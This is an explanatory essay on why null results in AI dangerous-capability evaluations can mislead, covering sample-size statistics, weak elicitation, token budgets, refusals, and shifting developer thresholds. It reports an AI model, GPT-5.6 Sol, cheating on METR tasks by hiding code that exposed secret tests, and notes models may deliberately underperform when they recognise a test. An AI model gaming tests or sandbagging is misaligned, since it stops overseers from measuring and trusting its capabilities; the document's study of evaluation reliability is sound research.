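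Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This matters for judgements like Anthropic's on Opus 5.5, which relied on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1, because two models can look alike when a test is too small to detect the difference between them.

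Kaur also argues that zero harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than one. For example, if an evaluator uses AdvBench's 520 prompts to judge whether the true rate of harmful outputs is 1% or 0.5%, zero harmful outputs divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14. One harmful output divides them by about 7, because about five would be expected at a 1% rate. Both results favor the lower rate, so the example doesn't show reassuring evidence outweighing alarming evidence. Kaur agrees that the original asymmetry holds when the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, since one reproduced success nearly settles that question and zero successes are only weak evidence.

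A release committee may not need 95% confidence. If a dangerous model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the test's sensitivity is the probability of seeing at least one success in n attempts, or 1 − 0.99^n. In the earlier example of a company with a 10% prior and safeguards costing 5, a null result became useful once sensitivity passed 0.55, which takes about 80 attempts. If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the company needs a little over 300 attempts.

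### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

To let testers stop as soon as the answer is clear, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test. Testers choose two success rates, one at the threshold and one well below it. After each attempt, they update the ratio of how likely the results are under one rate to how likely they are under the other, and they stop when this ratio passes a limit fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

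No valid rule can clear a model at a 1% threshold after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would then pass more than 5% of the time. The sequential test therefore saves attempts only when compared with larger designs that allow a success or two, such as the one with 473 attempts.

Stopping early without a proper rule weakens the guarantee. Suppose testers plan 473 attempts with one success allowed, but stop after 299 if they have seen no successes. Using either rule alone, they would wrongly clear a model with a 1% success rate at most 5% of the time, but using both raises that to about 7.6%.

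Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, built a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. Estimates near zero look precise after few attempts, so testing could stop before a rare success appears. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the tool therefore requires the range of plausible rates to shrink to one percentage point instead of five, at the default settings. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, and Pilditch checked it separately. Even a one-point range can include success rates that matter to an attacker with 1,000 tries.

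Companies also test for many capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten of them, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which raises the requirement for each capability from 299 failures to 528. The Simes method is less strict and uses the ranking of the ten results. A company needs neither correction if it claims only that all ten capabilities are below the threshold. That claim is false if even one capability reaches the threshold, and the test for that capability already limits the chance of a wrong clearance to 5%.

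### Attempts that fail together

Every figure so far assumes independent attempts, but attempts in real test sets are rarely independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will tend to fail on the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. Zero successes, which seemed to rule out rates above 1%, then rules out only rates above roughly 3.4%.

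When a skilled tester adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the whole session counts as one attempt, even if it includes a hundred prompts. Kaur considers counting them as a hundred attempts the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their own results. One session can still provide strong evidence. If an expert's session would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed session divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide the same evidence, if dangerous models gave harmful answers to 0.1% of them and safe models to 0.05%.

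Dependence between steps is the most serious problem for the step-by-step method. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's campaigns begin with a prompt that makes every step work, and the other 90% fail at every step. Testers who start afresh each time will measure a 10% success rate at each of two steps and multiply the two to get 1%, but the true chance of completing both is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover such hidden causes and that the test doesn't check for them. If the steps may depend on one another in any way, the forty Gemini failures are no stronger evidence than forty failures at the whole task, and the upper limit goes back up to about 9%.

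Every attempt can fail because a tool is faulty, the prompt is badly chosen, or the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. In each case, the formula gives a tighter bound with every new failure, although the testers learn nothing more about the model.

### Tasks that nobody sampled

The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but the repeats improve the estimate of benchmark accuracy far more than the estimate of generalised accuracy.

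An attacker doesn't draw tasks from that population either, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. A model might be able to exploit only one rare type of software flaw, which appears in one test task in 10,000. It would almost certainly fail every one of 299 random test tasks, but an attacker who discovered the ability would use it every time. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' requests, so nobody can say how closely the test prompts match them.

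When a representative sample does exist, testers can bound the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure they have never seen, even one they didn't think to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) present a method for this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* and try it on records of real coding sessions. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough, and the guarantee still holds. The method requires sessions that resemble future use or differ from it in a known way. A company can get those for everyday coding from its past users, but it has nothing comparable for the design of biological weapons.

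*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) analyses when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them. If testers know every setting where the model will operate and can sample tasks from each, and the settings overlap, one pool of tasks can serve them all, and the number of tasks required grows only slowly as settings are added. If the settings have nothing in common, a hundred of them may need about a hundred times as much testing as one.

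Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider a model that is either correct on every input or wrong on one small hidden block of them. With about a trillion possible inputs and a block of 1,001, testers could make 270 million queries and still miss the block at least 75% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if the block contains dangerous successes instead of errors. An ordinary user would almost never hit the block by chance, but someone who had planted it, or who could search more cleverly than the testers, might find it.

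This is a worst case, and a model's abilities are unlikely to be scattered so arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues describe a mathematical family in which any faulty member is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests exposes it. Dangerous skills probably lie between these extremes. A model that can exploit one kind of software flaw can usually exploit some others, and the more this holds, the more informative a broad null result is. Testers can check this by seeing whether earlier models that succeeded on the test tasks also succeeded on different tasks the testers had held back.

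## How weak elicitation produces null results

A model can fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers set the model up badly. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test got from a model and what a determined user could get.

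Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. Meta once concluded from cyber tests that one of its models had no dangerous hacking ability. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%, according to Stein-Perlman. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests were poor evidence for that conclusion. Weak elicitation lowers a test's sensitivity, so a dangerous model tested the same way might also have scored 5%.

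### Too few tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, uses tokens for every command it types and every result it reads. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt, mainly to save money. If the agent reaches this cap, called a token budget, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent was one step from finishing.

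Until late 2025, the token cap rarely changed a result. Agents lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, then ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

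AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose that testers give this model five attempts at a task and report the capability if it succeeds at least once. Their test has a sensitivity of 0.23 at the smaller budget and 0.83 at the larger one. The company in the earlier example, with a 10% prior, needed a sensitivity above 0.55 before a null result could change its decision, so a null result at the smaller budget would not change it.

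Extra attempts can sometimes make up for a small token budget per attempt. At a 5% success rate, 35 short attempts also give a sensitivity of 0.83, and they use fewer tokens in total than five long ones. But this works only if a short attempt has some chance of success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens agents need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks. Where it holds, a fixed budget per attempt cuts off the longest tasks first. The sensitivity on those tasks is zero, so more failed attempts would add no evidence.

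AISI saw this happen on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

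At that point a tester could truthfully have reported that no model had completed either of AISI's simulated attacks. In the spring, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both. It was a more capable model, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain the whole change. But no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded another null result.

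A small budget also hides differences between models, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human roughly 2 hours when they can use 2.5 million tokens, and one that takes roughly 14 hours when they can use 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer who tests on a small budget may decide that a new model is safe because it scored about the same as its predecessor, when a larger budget might have shown a difference.

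### Where a bigger budget matters

The effect varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how performance changed with the token budget on seven benchmarks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five of these, with ten attempts per task. In half of the attempts, the model received automated feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

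| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
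| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

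The other two benchmarks were The Last Ones and a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, for which McFadyen and colleagues used existing AISI data. On the shorter tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a small token budget weakens a null result in hacking more than it weakens one in clinical reasoning. But McFadyen and colleagues used one simple kind of agent software throughout, and they warn that a flat curve may reflect the set-up as much as the model.

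The returns from using more tokens do fall eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but past a certain point continuing one long run was no better than starting fresh attempts. Testers who plot score against tokens can at least see whether the curve was still rising when they stopped. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

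Cost does little to justify a small budget on a single important task. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, the 299 failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $3,000. Doing the same for all 71 hacking tasks would cost over $200,000, so testers need to choose which tasks to test this thoroughly.

### Tools, agent software and single attempts

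A model without the right tools may fail a task that it would find easy with them. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas. On one family of tasks, accuracy was near zero when models had to answer directly and about two-thirds when they could use tools to search a fixed collection of documents. A biology test without web access could mislead in the same way, since a real attacker would have a browser.

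Agent software connects a model to its tools, passes commands and results between them, and controls how much of its own history the model can see. Poor agent software can make a strong model look weak, as scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, suggest. On part of this set, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain all of the difference. Stein-Perlman presumes that it does, and complains that Anthropic should have explained the discrepancy. If the threshold for concern had been set between 0.24 and 0.51, the older model would have crossed it in METR's set-up, but neither model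 would have crossed it in Anthropic's.

Testers who allow only one attempt can miss abilities that a model shows only some of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher fairly easily. A model with a 10% success rate has a 10% chance of passing if it gets one attempt and a 65% chance if it gets ten. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic was giving its models one attempt at such tasks.

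A test can miss most of what a model can do without any single obvious mistake, because small weaknesses in its set-up can compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine features of the set-up, such as tools, agent software and reasoning settings. If each one preserves 90% of a model's ability and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. At 95% each, 63% remains. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice a good choice for one feature can make up for a bad choice for another.

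### Refusals and further training

Refusals can hide an ability completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and get better at biology, the copy beat the approximate expert score of 20%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares open-weight models with and without their safeguards, and in both model families it covers, the gap in dangerous ability was wider for larger models. If that pattern is general, a test that counts refusals as failures will miss more dangerous ability as models grow. A model might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, and better tools or a larger budget would not fix that.

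OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to find out the worst that an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

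The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests, lower on the other three, and about the same as o3 on tests that SecureBio ran.

In hacking, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and the browser rarely helped because 74% of the time the trained model didn't try to use it. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and ways of sampling many answers, none of which added more than four percentage points. This makes their null result much stronger than one from testing only the released version, because they looked for an elicitation gap in several ways and found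 only a small one.

The researchers did not try every elicitation method. They used simple agent software and small training sets, and they did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the hacking tests, the model often mismanaged its time, had trouble using its tools or stopped too soon. Better agent software might fix some of those faults, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if someone develops it after release. Anyone interpreting a null result for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet.

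The comparison with o3 is another weak point. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that the trained model was generally no more capable than o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold. But OpenAI had not explained that placement, despite o3's strong biology results. If the placement was wrong, training gpt-oss thoroughly would not correct it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

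A test can also become meaningless when a model finds a way around the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method, which is to estimate how long each task would take a human expert, fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

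METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. Each of METR's three ways of scoring such attempts has a drawback:

- METR's usual practice is to count them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. That is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But a model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so this figure could be too low.
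- Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. This is probably too high as a measure of software skill, since finding a hidden answer is often much easier than doing the work.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but it also leaves no data at all for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why this estimate is so uncertain.

METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so better elicitation might have produced more honest attempts. The estimate would still have been unreliable, because the tests have few long tasks. METR (2026) had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

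METR therefore relied on other evidence to place the model below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The long-term trend and OpenAI's own benchmark scores suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called a low-risk, "on-trend" improvement.

The argument is reasonable when the best existing models are far below the threshold, as they probably were in June. But the trend comes partly from earlier tests, so if those tests understated recent models' capabilities, the trend does too. The argument also gets weaker with every release, because models that stay on trend will eventually cross any fixed threshold. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,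 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What real users can achieve

Strong elicitation, by contrast, can overstate what real users would achieve. Testers often give a model credit if any of its answers is right, but a user has to know which one to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and only 9 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues also scored only the first or last answer in each attempt without feedback, which lowered the results on most benchmarks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that extra attempts by ten leading models produced more right answers, but the agents often failed to pick them out.

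Needing many attempts is less of a handicap in hacking, where an attacker can check each attempt quickly, than in biology, where each check takes laboratory work. But failed attempts against a live system may attract attention. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

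The objection is weaker for token budgets. AISI's larger budgets required no special skill and cost about as much as an inexpensive lunch. Token prices are also falling, so budgets that only a rich attacker can afford today may soon be affordable to anyone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that installing and running such agents is still somewhat difficult but is quickly getting easier, partly because chatbots can help.

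The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on whom the null result is about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at small budgets about people with fewer resources. A company that tests its model on a modest budget could honestly claim that the model would give a casual user little help, but it could not use the same test to rule out that the model has reached a threshold that concerns a well-funded team.

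If strong elicitation overstates the danger, it causes more false alarms, but the company in the earlier example could tolerate many of them. Its original test caught 80% of dangerous models, flagged 5% of harmless ones and was worth 2.375. Suppose stronger elicitation catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 30% of harmless ones. The test is now worth 2.675, and a null result leaves a 0.8% probability of danger instead of 2.3%. At the same 95% detection rate, the new test remains better than the original until it flags about 37% of harmless models.

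That result depends on safeguards having a low cost. If responding to an alarm meant pausing development at a cost of 60, the original test would be worth 0.5, because an alarm would raise the probability of danger to 64%, barely enough to justify the pause. With the stronger elicitation, an alarm would raise the probability to only 26%, so the company would continue development even after an alarm, and the test would be worth nothing.

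## How the threshold decides what a null result means

Even when testers draw out everything a model can do, they have to compare its performance with a threshold for concern. The developer usually sets that threshold and chooses the tasks used to measure it. The same model can therefore get a null result at one company and raise an alarm at another, or fall below a threshold only because its developer reworded the threshold a few months earlier.

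### From a harm to a threshold to a test

Developers begin with a harm they fear and ask what a model would have to do to make that harm much more likely. The answer becomes the capability threshold. They then look for indicator tests, since they can rarely test the threshold directly. Either step can go wrong even if the testing is faultless.

The first step involves more choices than the finished threshold suggests. CB-2, the threshold for new weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), assumes a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19 and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It also assumes that such a team is held back by the lack of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be a few hundred. If the real obstacle is instead months of failed experiments, a model could remove it by giving constant help that shortens the work,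 and still fall short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the missing specialist as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

A threshold can also be too vague for any result to contradict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without measurable conditions.

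For the second step, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI developers), describes three common kinds of test. The one that needs the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one its developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck test measures one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation covers a large part of the attack, for example by asking novices to carry out its core steps with and without the model.

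A bottleneck test can give a strong null result. If an attack requires a certain skill, and neither the attackers nor the model has it, the attack fails however good the model is at everything else. But this holds only if the experts are right that the skill is necessary. A threat simulation doesn't depend on that assumption, but it costs much more and still leaves out whatever the designers thought too dangerous or too slow to include.

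Each step limits the test's sensitivity. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models are dangerous in the way the threshold describes, that 80% of those have the skill the indicator measures, and that the test draws out the skill 80% of the time. The test then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of dangerous models, just short of the 55% at which a null result became useful to the company in the earlier example. More attempts and bigger token budgets can improve only the last figure, so even perfect elicitation would raise the total only to 64%.

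### Too easy or too hard

Imagine a series of ten biology tasks, from answering a textbook question (task 1) to guiding a novice through a whole laboratory procedure (task 10). A model becomes dangerous when it can do task 7. A company builds five models in turn, and the hardest tasks they can do are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

If the company sets its alarm at task 4, only the first model gets a null result. The next two set off the alarm although they are harmless, and no later model will get a null result from this test. If it sets the alarm at task 10, all five models get a null result, including the two dangerous ones. Only an alarm at task 7 or 8 separates the three harmless models from the two dangerous ones, but in practice nobody knows where the danger starts.

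The earlier example shows what these errors cost. The company puts the probability of danger at 10% and would lose 100 if it left a dangerous model unprotected. It can respond to an alarm with safeguards that cost 5 or, in the more expensive version of the example, with a pause that costs 60.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Probability of danger after a null | Value if the response costs 5 | Value if the response costs 60 |
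|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.355 | 0 |
| Middling | 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 2.375 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 0% | 9.1% | 0 | 0.4 |

A null result from the easy test is the most reassuring of the three, but only 9% of models get one. The hard test returns a null result 99% of the time, and that result barely changes the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. The hard test has some value only when the response to a positive result has large downsides, because its rare positive results are reliable enough to justify a pause.

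The main argument for hard tests is that people can dismiss success on easier ones. A model that answers difficult virology questions may only be repeating what a patient person could find online, so its success won't persuade anyone to halt development. When models passed such tests in the past, developers wrote harder ones, and people could dismiss success on those too. It would be much harder to dismiss a trial in which novices with a model made a harmless virus from start to finish and novices without one could not. People who disagree about the danger might agree in advance that this result would justify strict measures.

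The opposing argument is that such a trial detects the danger only once it has arrived. It also takes months, during which the company may release another model. Until the trial succeeds, anyone who argues for caution must answer the objection that no model has passed the hard test, even though dangerous models would usually fail it too.

Developers can use both kinds of test in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with a comparison to older models, moving to bottleneck tests if that doesn't settle the question, and running a threat simulation if no bottleneck remains. This works well for models at either extreme of capability. But a model that passes the easy test in the table and fails the hard one has a 9.9% probability of being dangerous, almost exactly the company's estimate before testing. Many of today's leading models are in this position for biology, so their developers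 need tests of medium difficulty or must rely on judgement.

### Safety margins and early warnings

If the company with the ten tasks sets its alarm at task 6 to add a safety margin, the third model triggers it while still harmless, and the company has one release cycle to prepare. The margin has to be at least as wide as the biggest jump in ability between rounds of testing. If the company had gone straight from a model that could do task 5 to one that could do task 8, an alarm at task 6 would have given no warning.

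Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a rule for how long a null result should hold. The company would test again whenever effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. Its tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so a null result was supposed to hold until the next round with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Under the revised policy, the company would informally estimate how further scaling would affect the results. That was more honest than promising a margin it could not reliably measure, but readers could no longer tell how much growth a null result was meant to cover.

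Google DeepMind sets an early-warning "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, and that the company was speeding up its work on safeguards. This is more useful than reporting only "not reached", because it helps determine when to start preparing even if it doesn't affect the release.

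Anthropic builds a safety margin into its threshold for AI research. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes, treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a potential early warning. The outcome Anthropic fears most is an "effective scaleup" of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold within a year.

The policy's own example shows how wide this margin is. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Thousandfold growth would be just over three normal years of progress in one, and ten-billionfold growth would be between ten and eleven. At the lower end, the margin is therefore only the difference between doubling and roughly tripling the pace, and research that speeds itself up could cross it quickly.

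### What the current thresholds require

The table below paraphrases OpenAI's policy of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
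| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist in developing new ones | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
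| Google DeepMind, first levels | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same danger, but their higher levels for weapons differ. A model that could help an expert design a new virus but could not carry the project through to dissemination might reach OpenAI's Critical level and still fall short of CB-2.

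The levels for AI research are further apart. A model that tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the fivefold mark in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level is lower than both, so a null result at High is a much stronger claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High. That is a bold claim for July 2026, when Anthropic's models were already writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. OpenAI's models may have been less useful to its researchers than Anthropic's were, but a reader would want to know how OpenAI ruled out that its models were equivalent to a good engineer.

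In cybersecurity, OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as High but places them below Critical because they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets unaided. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which Mowshowitz calls odd. The company runs many cyber tests and reports the scores, but it can't use them to place a model below a threshold.

A null result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates matter because if testers compared each new model with whatever else was currently available, including rival chatbots, the difference would shrink as the rivals improved. Every company could then report that its own model added little, even if all the models together had made weapons much easier to build.

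### When the threshold moves

Anthropic's August Risk Report judged the company's models against two thresholds that it had reworded since the previous report, in February.

Until May 2026, the threshold for new weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report says that Anthropic's models may give those actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. This suggests that the models might have crossed the old threshold.

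Anthropic's policy says the company revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Its system card for Opus 4.8, released that same month, called the change a clarification. The card adds, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that Anthropic's past arguments that a model had not reached the old threshold would also work for the new one. That is probably true, because the new threshold is harder to reach. But a model that doesn't reach the new threshold may still have reached the old one, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* counts the change as a weakening of the policy.

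Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research twice. In April it specified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not its researchers' productivity, since doubling researchers' output need not double the rate of discovery. In July it addressed the case where progress would have slowed without AI. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace and AI tools triple that, the overall pace is 1.5 times the old one. Under the July wording, the model does not cross the threshold, even though AI has had a dramatic effect.

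In METR's November estimate, AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Even a factor of 3 would not contradict Anthropic's null result if other causes, such as ideas becoming harder to find, had slowed progress enough to offset the speedup.

Anthropic says it made the July change so that the threshold would mark the start of runaway self-improvement. If gains from AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, there is good reason to expect the trend to continue at its present pace. But the slowdown might end. A model that already triples the pace of research would then cross the threshold without becoming any more capable, and readers of the earlier null result would have had no warning.

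Some revisions clearly correct a bad proxy. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not call for those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. Anthropic has also added thresholds, including one in 2025 for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the line. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it.

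The revision to the new-weapons threshold looks more like a way of preserving a null result than a correction to a poor proxy. Anthropic now considers a different kind of help the main concern, but it has not shown that significant help to a well-resourced team is harmless. The practical loss is smaller than this suggests, because a model that crossed CB-2 would oblige the company to extend its protections to more kinds of biological request, and it has already done so on recent models. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share recommendations for detecting them with policymakers. With a null result, Anthropic can postpone this work, though governments might want it before a model can fully replace a specialist.

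Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can at least see that the wording changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without such logs and stated reasons for the changes, observers can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Even with a log, a null result under the new wording shouldn't be counted with those under the old wording, because it was judged against a different criterion.

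### When the tests run out

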